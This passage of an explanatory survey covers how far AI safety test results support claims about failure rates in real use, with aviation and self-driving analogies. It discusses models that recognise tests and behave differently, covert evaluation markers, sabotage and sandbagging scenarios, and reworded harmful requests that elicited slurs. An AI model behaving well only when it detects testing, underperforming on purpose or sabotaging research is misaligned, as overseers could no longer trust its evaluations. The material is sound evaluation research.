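|---|---|---|---|
| Q, used in the test | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| P, in real use | 70% | 30% | 30% |

More often than not, 520 draws from Q will contain no failures. The bound of 0.57% would then be true of Q, even though the model fails on 30% of the requests in use. With even fewer role-plays in Q and even more in P, the failure rate could be as close to zero as we like on Q and as close to 100% as we like on P.

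To say anything about P, the evaluator needs an assumption that links it to the test distribution. One such assumption is that no request is more than R times as likely in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most R times the rate in the test, so with R = 3, the bound of 0.57% becomes 1.7%. In the role-play example, R is 300 and the bound is above 100%.

Wu and colleagues use a different link, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. The two failure rates can't differ by more than this distance. Here it is 29.9 percentage points, exactly the gap between 0.1% and 30%. Both links also assume that the model treats a given prompt the same way in a test as in use.

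Kaur compared two public lists of prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to measure how far the lists are from ordinary use. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests. Kaur scored the similarity of pairs of prompts in two ways, by their words and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Benchmark prompts were on average a little over three times as similar to each other (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (0.057 and 0.055).

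Kaur takes this as evidence that the linking assumption isn't harmless. That seems right, but the measurement can't replace the assumption, because neither score gives a value for R or for the total variation distance. Some separation is also unsurprising, since most chatbot users aren't asking for anything harmful. By another measure, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries. This is some evidence against Kaur's description of the two lists as partly redundant, but it supports the point that agreement between them wouldn't establish much about ordinary use.

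Kaur stresses that the comparison covers only ordinary traffic. Both lists could be far from everyday questions and still close to what attackers send, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for checking this, and considers building one more urgent than making the existing benchmarks longer.

### One sample for several distributions

An evaluator who is unsure which distribution will apply can try to certify the failure rate under several at once. Testing each separately multiplies the amount of testing by the number of distributions. Wu and colleagues show that one shared sample can be enough if the distributions overlap.

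The evaluator draws prompts from a single sampling distribution q. To estimate the failure rate under another distribution p, the evaluator weights each failure on a prompt z by p(z)/q(z) and averages over all the prompts, much as Angell and colleagues weight replies from their altered model. If q rarely produces prompts that are common under p, a few failures get enormous weights and the estimate becomes erratic. The chi-squared divergence measures this danger:

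χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(z)²/q(z) − 1

The chi-squared divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. For a family of distributions, the evaluator can look for the distribution q that makes the largest divergence between q and any member of the family as small as possible. That smallest value is the family's chi-squared radius, V.

We can calculate it for the role-play example if the requests within each group have the same distribution throughout. Estimating the failure rate under P from a sample of Q would be hopeless, because the divergence is 0.3²/0.001 + 0.7²/0.999 − 1, or 89.5, and every role-play would count 300 times. A sampling distribution with 15% role-plays does far better:

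- for P, 0.3²/0.15 + 0.7²/0.85 − 1 = 0.18
- for Q, 0.001²/0.15 + 0.999²/0.85 − 1 = 0.17

No other mixture brings the larger of the two below 0.17, so this is the radius. For m distributions, an error tolerance ε and a probability δ of missing it, Wu and colleagues prove that the number of prompts needed is at most a constant times

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

With separate tests, m takes the place of 1 + V. Here that means 2 instead of about 1.17.

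The saving in prompts grows with the number of distributions. Suppose there are four kinds of prompt and six customers, each sending a different pair of kinds in equal numbers. If the evaluator samples all four kinds equally, the divergence is 1 for every customer, so 1 + V is 2 instead of 6. Suppose 2,000 prompts, 500 of each kind, produce 5 failures of the first kind and 15 of the second. For the customer who sends those two kinds, each of the 20 failures counts double, so the estimated failure rate is 40/2,000, or 2%. The estimates for the other five customers come from the same 2,000 prompts. But if there were four customers and each sent a single kind that nobody else sent, 1 + V would be 4 and sharing the sample would save no prompts.

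The method also works for some infinite families of distributions. Suppose a program includes each of k optional jailbreak instructions with the same probability θ. Each value of θ gives a different distribution, and an evaluator may not know which one attackers' prompts will resemble. Wu and colleagues prove that one sample can cover all values of θ between 0 and 1, and that its size needs to grow only slightly faster than the square root of k.

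To calculate the weights, the evaluator has to know how likely each prompt is under every distribution. Programs make this possible, because if two versions differ only in how often they produce plain requests and role-plays, the ratio between a prompt's probabilities under them is known. Nobody can calculate such ratios for real traffic. The number of samples needed also grows as 1/ε², which is 10,000 when rates are estimated to within one percentage point and a million for a tenth of a point. Shared samples are therefore useful for failures that happen a few per cent of the time and much less so for rare ones.

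### Forecasting the worst of many more prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict rare failures in a much larger deployment. Most of them work at Anthropic, whose models they tested. They rely on each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can differ widely between prompts that all pass a small test.

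The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it. Extending the line gives the expected score for rarer prompts. A straight line means that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The table shows an invented example in which that factor is two.

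| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 | forecast |

In this case, an evaluator who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failures.

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average, their forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, while a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve was wrong by a factor of about 250. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler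 method.

They also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Even these errors were small in absolute terms because the probabilities were so small, but such forecasts would be of limited help to a developer who needs to know whether a risk is one in a million or one in a thousand.

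Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous answer, because it is quick to compute from the model's token probabilities. Replies that gave the same information in other words didn't count. Angell and colleagues suggest that their more efficient estimates of each request's harm rate could replace this shortcut. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting any reply that contained a telltale keyword. Those forecasts were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed more often than not.

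Unlike a Clopper-Pearson interval, the forecast depends on an assumption about the model, that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues support this assumption with extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, the line becomes nearly straight at high scores. They argue for the Gumbel type by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

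*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) is more cautious, pointing out that the line isn't straight for several common distributions, including the bell curve, even though the maximum of bell-curve values does approach the Gumbel type. For a standard bell curve, one value in 100 exceeds 2.33 and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A straight line through these points predicts that one in 100,000 will exceed 4.62, but the true figure is 4.26. When Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they reached. We would expect this if the real line bends the same way.

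The opposite error is more dangerous. If a kind of task makes up one in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. When the test contains none, the line describes only the other tasks, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns that the forecast may be far too low. This can happen even when the test and the deployment have the same distribution.

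An evaluator could first try to check the shape of the tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) distinguishes heavy tails, in which extreme values are more common than a straight line predicts, from exponential tails, which fit the line, and bounded tails, which end at a maximum. It warns that estimates of tail shape can produce false positives. It proposes a protocol, fixed before the data come in, that includes checking how well the curve fits and whether the answer changes with the cut-off for extreme values, but ten scores are very few for such checks.

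Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and always drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution. They note that real attackers adapt to the model, so they also suggest using the method after release. A developer can then add scores from real traffic, check whether the line still fits, and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

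## Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

Any inference from tests to real use assumes that the model behaves the same way in both. It may not if something about the tests lets it distinguish them from real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a 10 × 10 grid without stepping in lava.

A generator produces 1,000 test layouts, all with blue guardrails around the bridge over the lava. In real use, half the layouts have no guardrails, although the lava is just as deadly. One agent always avoids the lava. Another also tries to take as few steps as possible, so it follows the safe path when there are guardrails and takes a risky shortcut when there are none. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent 100,000 times in both settings.

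| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The second agent must fail on about 97% of the layouts without guardrails, since these make up half of the layouts in use and cause nearly all its failures. A small sample can miss a rare failure, but this one is common enough that five layouts from real use would have a 96% chance of exposing it. A million more layouts from the test generator would only make the 0.008% estimate more precise, because they would all have guardrails.

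This can happen even if the agent has no concept of a test. Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that relies on guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. It could do just as well in the tests, much as copies of BERT that behaved very differently had nearly equal scores.

### The argument and its premises

Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the tester observes only a finite set of interactions, that the system can respond to a signal correlated with testing, and that there are two possible systems that act identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. Each possible test result then has the same probability under both systems, so no result can be evidence for one over the other.

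The proof is short because the third premise contains most of the conclusion. Plus and quus satisfy that premise without any signal. The signal matters because it explains how two systems can agree on every test in a large suite and still differ on ordinary inputs.

A second result limits how much a system's behaviour can differ inside and outside a test. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between what the system observes and whether it is in a test. This measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. If the two settings are equally likely, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2I). If guardrails are the only clue in the grid, I is about 0.22, so the failure rates could differ by up to 66 percentage points. The bound guarantees a difference of at most one point only if I is 0.00005 or less.

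None of this shows that any actual model behaves this way. To show that a language model could, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 1,500 examples. The model was trained to give one label after an instruction announcing an evaluation and another after one announcing deployment. It chose correctly on every new prompt. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases. It gave the evaluation label 458 times when the new wording announced a test and 501 times when it announced real use. The model had apparently learned to react to particular words rather than to the difference between testing and use.

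Santos-Grueiro answers the objection that training favours simple, consistent behaviour by pointing out how easy this training was. That answer is weak, because the examples directly rewarded the switch, which ordinary training may not do. The paper also denies that good behaviour in tests implies deception, or that testing is useless.

The theorem does change how much an evaluator can learn from repeated passes. Suppose the evaluator starts with three hypotheses:

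- an 80% chance that the model is safe
- a 10% chance that it fails on one request in 100, in tests and in use
- a 10% chance that it often fails in use but recognises this suite and behaves well throughout it

After 520 passes, the second probability falls to 0.06%, but the third rises slightly, to 11%. Ten thousand more passes would leave it at 11%. If the model recognises the suite as a whole, all the passes reflect one decision, so together they provide no more evidence about its behaviour in use than a single pass.

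### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by having 12 models rate how test-like conversations seemed, using a collection of 746 transcripts from tests and real use. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 76% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The comparison is imprecise, because 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations depended on which model had written the replies.

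Some tests are much easier to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify whether its own transcripts came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from ordinary ChatGPT traffic. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py.

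Given these figures, the total variation distance must be at least 93 percentage points, so the linking assumption based on it would allow almost any failure rate in use. A large suite might also contain little evidence. Suppose a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, and it recognised 98.9% of a suite of 520. Only about six tests would provide evidence about real use, and passing all six would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 39%.

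That is a worst case, partly because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. In two groups of alignment tests, mentions of an evaluation appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. Such mentions also become more common during some training runs. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

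Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also miss cases where it recognises a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested 11.0% of the time and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. This makes it harder to interpret the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which found that its model mentioned testing about as often in most safety tests as in real use. The exception was jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The developers think this may be useful, since a model should also notice real jailbreak attempts.

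### Regularities in lists, templates and generators

Keeping test prompts private makes it harder to train models on them but doesn't hide their format. GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's private tests as easily as public ones.

If a template's fixed text reveals the test, filling the gaps with new values doesn't hide it. An experiment by Donnelly and colleagues suggests that a list in a uniform format has the same weakness. They trained a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The table shows how often the original model mentioned two kinds of suspicion and how often the copy added the sign.

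| Prompts | Original suspects an evaluator | Original notes a test question | Copy adds § |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | 0.0% | 34.5% | 90.8% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful requests | 7.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| SG-Bench, original harmful requests | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SG-Bench, jailbreak versions | 29.5% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| WildChat, real conversations | 9.5% | 7.5% | 7.7% |

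The exam format was by far the strongest cue. Plain harmful requests raised only slightly more suspicion than real conversations, some of which also contain jailbreaks. The sign is an imperfect measure of suspicion because the copy never added it to the StrongREJECT answers, although the original model sometimes suspected an evaluator on those prompts.

A model that generates tests can vary them far more than a template can, but patterns in its output may let the tested model recognise the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. They defined each scenario by filling four slots: the aim of the research, the method, whether the research was on the tested model itself, and whether that model worked alone. A second model then played the user and made up the output of the tested model's tools. With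 the standard version of the simulation software, this second model sometimes supplied suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake output.

Souly and colleagues rebuilt the test environment to resemble a real coding assistant. They then ran ordinary coding tasks from their own institute through it and asked models to tell these runs from real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, because the task itself was unusual. Repairing the generator can therefore reduce cues in the environment across every test at once, but it doesn't address cues in the task.

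Souly and colleagues point out that a suspicious-looking task doesn't weaken the inference from test behaviour to behaviour in real use if the same task would look equally suspicious in real use. Models rarely get such high-stakes tasks in real use today, so nobody can check whether it would.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. This is reassuring if the models would have behaved the same way without suspecting a test. But the researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it.

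The evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite a 2026 study in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding that only five of 25 models changed their rate of compliance with harmful requests by more than one percentage point when they thought their answers were being observed.

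Anthropic tried to suppress Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of evaluation awareness. According to the passage quoted in thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated modestly more often with misuse and harmful instructions, but its results on other tests changed little. One explanation is that ordinary tests make the model look safer than it is. Another is that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be equally suspicious of real attackers. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of a later Anthropic experiment, describes the same pattern, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

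The bias can also go the other way. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a simulation because it recognises that its actions have no real consequences. It might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous capabilities, or cheat to do well. So an evaluator who knows only that a model recognised a test can't tell whether to raise or lower the measured failure rate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model mentioned testing so often.

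### Real conversations, monitoring and activations

The most direct remedy is to build tests from real use. Williams and colleagues take a past conversation without identifying details, cut it off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. The rates at which GPT-5.2 labelled these simulated conversations and real traffic as tests differed by at most a factor of 2.6.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that its predecessor's failure rates would continue, though they were more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by at least half. The worst forecast was of a model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences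 between the simulated environment and the real one.

Even a perfect simulation, like any random sample of limited size, would miss most very rare failures. Past conversations also can't cover tasks that only a new model makes possible. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which evaluators replay a real session and add the test at the end.

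Monitoring a model after release removes the need to infer its behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests. If a failure occurs in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, a developer who checks 8,500 random replies has a 95% chance of finding at least one case, provided the checks never miss one. Monitoring therefore works best for failures that are common in use but absent from the test suite, which are the ones tests hide most effectively. But it finds a failure only after users have met it, which is too late if a single case could be catastrophic.

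Evidence from inside the model could in principle distinguish two systems that pass the same tests. Heidari and colleagues found a direction in the activations of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance, but it hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention testing (correlations were below 0.19). They also cite a concern from earlier work that such a signal may reflect the format of a prompt rather than recognition of a test.

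The copy of Qwen3.5-27B allowed a stricter check, because the § sign shows when it classified a prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds of method for reading activations, and none reliably predicted the sign. Changing activations has worked better in at least one case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. By adjusting its activations, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. But they knew what difference to look for. If suppressing the signal that it is being tested doesn't change an ordinary model's behaviour, the evaluator can't tell whether the model would behave the same way in use or the method missed the signal that mattered.

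## Safety certification: from flight software to frontier AI models

Long before language models existed, regulators were approving software that people's lives depended on, and they could never test it enough. A requirement often quoted for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why this is less extreme than it sounds. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

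### A billion hours without a failure

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). For λ = 10^−9, it falls to 5% at about 3 × 10^9 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 10^−9, a tester therefore needs about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Running 1,000 copies at once would take about 340 years.

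In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement, a 10^−9 chance of failure per ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 10^10 hours on average before failing, which is more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

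They also asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from the way software improves as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would affect so few inputs that finding it would take another 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. (It is a coincidence that this matches the figure above.)

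Littlewood and Strigini call the same pattern a law of diminishing returns. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause the most failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

They also express the problem as a forecast. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and it runs for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. To be confident of a billion hours, the observer needs either about a billion hours of testing or very strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

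The more often people use software, the more testing it needs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing to show that it meets the flight requirement, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. To show with 95% confidence that we should expect at most one failure in some period, a tester needs about three times as many failure-free trials as there will be uses in that period. For a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day, a standard of one catastrophic reply in ten years would require about 1.1 trillion tests.

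Computers can now run far more tests than they could in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has moved the limits of what testing can establish, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the oracle that decides if each test passed is trustworthy. If there is a 1% chance that a judging model overlooks exactly the failures it should catch, running another billion prompts past the same judge does not reduce that doubt.

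### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, did the same calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years.

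That is the best case. If the cars caused deaths at the human rate, estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injury rates are easier to measure because injuries are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers.

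In 2016, Google's test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles. Commercial fleets have since driven much further, so companies can now say more about injuries. But they collected most of those miles after releasing the cars onto public roads. Kalra and Paddock asked what a company can show before release, and concluded that test-driving alone can't establish that the death rate is low enough.

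The calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, argues that nobody would develop such a vehicle without first taking many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence a company already had. That is a fair correction, but the company then has to justify its earlier confidence.

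### What certifiers rely on instead

Much of the evidence that aviation authorities use to approve aircraft concerns how developers build the software. Standards such as DO-178B for aircraft software and IEC 61508 for industrial systems recommend stricter practices for more critical software. Littlewood and Strigini don't doubt that good practice helps, but they can't derive a failure rate from it. Suppose a development method has produced ten systems and all ten met their targets. For someone who knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next system meets its target is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 11 in 12. That is far less confidence than the flight requirement seems to imply.

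Some of the standards acknowledge this gap. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements made during development, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. The paper also says that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

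In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini add that good practice is evidence for a different claim, that the software has no relevant faults at all. This claim is especially useful for systems with long lives, because an inspector who is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous fault can be at least 90% sure that it will never fail dangerously, however long people use it. But nobody can make this claim about a language model that samples from its whole vocabulary.

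Redundancy is another common source of confidence. Two teams write separate versions of a program, and the system compares their outputs. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together on one in a million. Suppose instead that 1% of inputs are difficult, and that each version fails only on those, independently, a tenth of the time. Each still fails on one input in 1,000 overall, but both fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times more often. In experiments, separately written programs did fail together more often than independence would predict. A developer who uses a second model to check the first one's replies should expect the same, because a request that confuses one model may well confuse the other.

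Certifiers can also limit where a system operates. A car that drives only by day in a few mapped suburbs doesn't need evidence about snow or mountain roads. The European aviation regulator EASA bases its 2024 guidance on machine learning on this idea. Applicants define an operating domain, show that their data cover it, and monitor whether the system stays inside it. ISO/PAS 8800, guidance from the same year on AI in road vehicles, also covers the choice of data, the safety argument and monitoring after release.

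An operating domain is an intended class that the developer can describe and often enforce. The provider of a general chatbot can't describe or enforce one as easily, because users can type anything. The provider can still limit which tools the model may use, as with the payment controller that Chow's method could verify. It can also monitor real conversations, which gives it far more data than any aircraft manufacturer has.

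Littlewood and Strigini also mention the option of setting a less demanding requirement for a system's first years. They consider this more honest than claiming a failure rate that nobody has demonstrated, because the public can then debate whether the risk is acceptable.

### Checking the claims in a system card

A regulator checking a developer's statements about a model must first work out which ones are testable. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tried this with the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*. Their method, LEST, uses software to pick out candidate sentences about self-harm, violent or harmful content, and bias. The software found 178, and three researchers judged that 56 of them contained a safety claim.

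Outsiders could test only 29 of these claims by sending prompts. Eighteen of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders couldn't repeat. Six were about a component on its own, such as a filter, and no prompt could objectively settle the last three.

The researchers then looked for matching prompts among 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public list of unsafe requests. A prompt matched only if the model's reply would be evidence about that particular claim, so a shared topic wasn't enough. They also checked whether a harmful reply would contradict the claim. A harmful reply would instead support one system card's statement that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts.

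| Claims in the two system cards | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety claims | 56 |
| Testable by prompting | 29 |
| Testable, with at least one matching prompt | 17 |
| Contradicted if the model complies with a harmful request | 11 |
| Contradicted by compliance, with at least one matching prompt | 9 |
| Contradicted by at least one confirmed reply | 6 |

Claude refused 94 of the 97 original requests and GPT-5.5 refused 93. LEST then produced 1,836 variants by replacing words, adding or deleting adjectives and adverbs, paraphrasing, swapping "I" and "a person", or substituting one social group for another. It looked for cases where a model refused the original request but complied with a variant. Three judging models flagged 312 such cases by majority vote, but the human reviewers confirmed only 19.

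In about half of the flagged cases, the variant no longer asked for anything harmful. Yet the researchers found that 89% of 150 variants checked from the whole set had kept the harmful intent. The search had concentrated the faulty tests among the apparent failures, because a model will usually answer a request that has become harmless. In most of the remaining cases the reviewers could settle, the model hadn't really complied. An evaluator who trusted the judging models would have reported failures on 9.1% of the variants of refused requests. The confirmed figure is 0.6%, which excludes any failures the judging models missed.

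The count of six contradicted claims also needs some care, because four of them depend on the same reply. Those four are about Claude and self-harm or mental health, a category in which the reviewers confirmed only one harmful reply from Claude. Another single reply contradicts the claim about bias.

In the system card, that claim describes results on a bias benchmark. It says that Claude declines to answer too many questions but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The counterexample is a list of slurs against Asian Americans, which Claude gave in answer to a reworded request and again in four repeat runs. Most people would call this a failure, but Anthropic could reply that it was reporting a benchmark result, while Moshood and colleagues read the sentence as a universal claim. Their annotators agreed only moderately about which claims a harmful reply would contradict. Developers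 could prevent such disputes by saying whether each statement describes a set of test results, a failure rate or all behaviour of a given kind.

Moshood and colleagues found nothing to contradict five of the claims, but they don't describe any of the five as verified. They report "no counterexample observed" for the three that had matching prompts and "not covered" for the two that had none. Readers can't make these distinctions from an ordinary benchmark score, because it doesn't show which claims the prompts tested.

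### Arguing that a model cannot do something

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For dangerous capabilities, developers have often argued that their model isn't able to cause the harm in question. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out how evaluations support this argument:

1. Evaluators list the ways in which the model could cause serious harm, such as helping someone break into a power company's network.
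2. For each, they choose proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler tasks that require some of the same abilities, such as finding known flaws in small programs.
3. They try to get the model to do these tasks.
4. If it can't, they conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous capability.

The conclusion covers every way of using the model, including with tools that nobody has built yet, while the evidence is a finite number of failed attempts. Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions that connect the evidence to the conclusion. The table gives their view of whether a developer could justify each assumption, first when people misuse a model and then when a model causes harm on its own.

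| Assumption | Misuse by people | Model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators have considered every route to harm | Possible, but difficult if the attacker is a state | Much harder, because the model may find routes that people miss |
| Nobody can cause the harm without the abilities that the proxy tasks test | Possible, with expert knowledge of the threat | No clear way to justify it |
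| The evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can | Possible, if evaluators have better access than attackers | No clear way to justify it |

The second assumption fails if the model can cause the same harm another way. A model that can't find flaws in programs might still get into the network by persuading an employee to reveal a password. The proxy task supports the argument only if a model must succeed at it to cause the harm.

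The third failed in the test of GPT-4 Turbo on memory errors, where new software around the model raised its score to 71%, and to 100% with several attempts per error. For misuse, evaluators only need to do better than attackers could. They can gain an advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, or by training it further on the dangerous task. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, so the safety case also depends on the company's security.

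If the model itself might cause harm, evaluators have to draw out performance close to the limit of its abilities. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it. Further training may bring out the hidden ability, but only for tasks where people can supply good examples. They can't do this for a kind of attack that no one has discovered.

Developers who want to keep training a model have to make a longer argument, because the model that worries them doesn't exist yet. They usually look for precursor abilities, weaker skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. They must assume that the precursors come first, that a scheduled test will fall in the gap, that they are tracking everything that improves the model, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart consider several of these assumptions impossible to justify with present knowledge. For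 a model that might act on its own, testing only after training ends may be too late, since the company could lose control of it during training or internal use.

They conclude that evaluations can't set an upper limit on what a model can do. This is strictly true, but failed attempts are stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the same evaluators nearly always elicit it from other models known to have it. Kaur recommends this control experiment. It doesn't help if the tested model hides its ability better than the reference models do.

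Once a model succeeds at the proxy tasks, the developer can no longer use this argument. The safety case then has to show that safeguards will prevent misuse, which brings back the questions about refusals and failure rates.

### What regulators could ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. The Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate or require providers to prove that a risk is absent. A provider can therefore meet the evaluation requirement without stating how large a failure rate its tests could have missed.

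The Act goes further for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants. It requires providers to test these systems against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose. Such a threshold leads naturally to a rate claim, although the Act lets the provider choose the number. Choosing that number is easier for a system with a single purpose than for a model that people use for almost everything.

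Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulation should also make developers list the assumptions behind a safety case, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. If the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop. Since they think developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, their rule could halt work on the most advanced models. People who think that goes too far could still support requiring the list, the justifications and the outside review. A published list would let outsiders see which assumption a safety case depends on most, and try to refute it.

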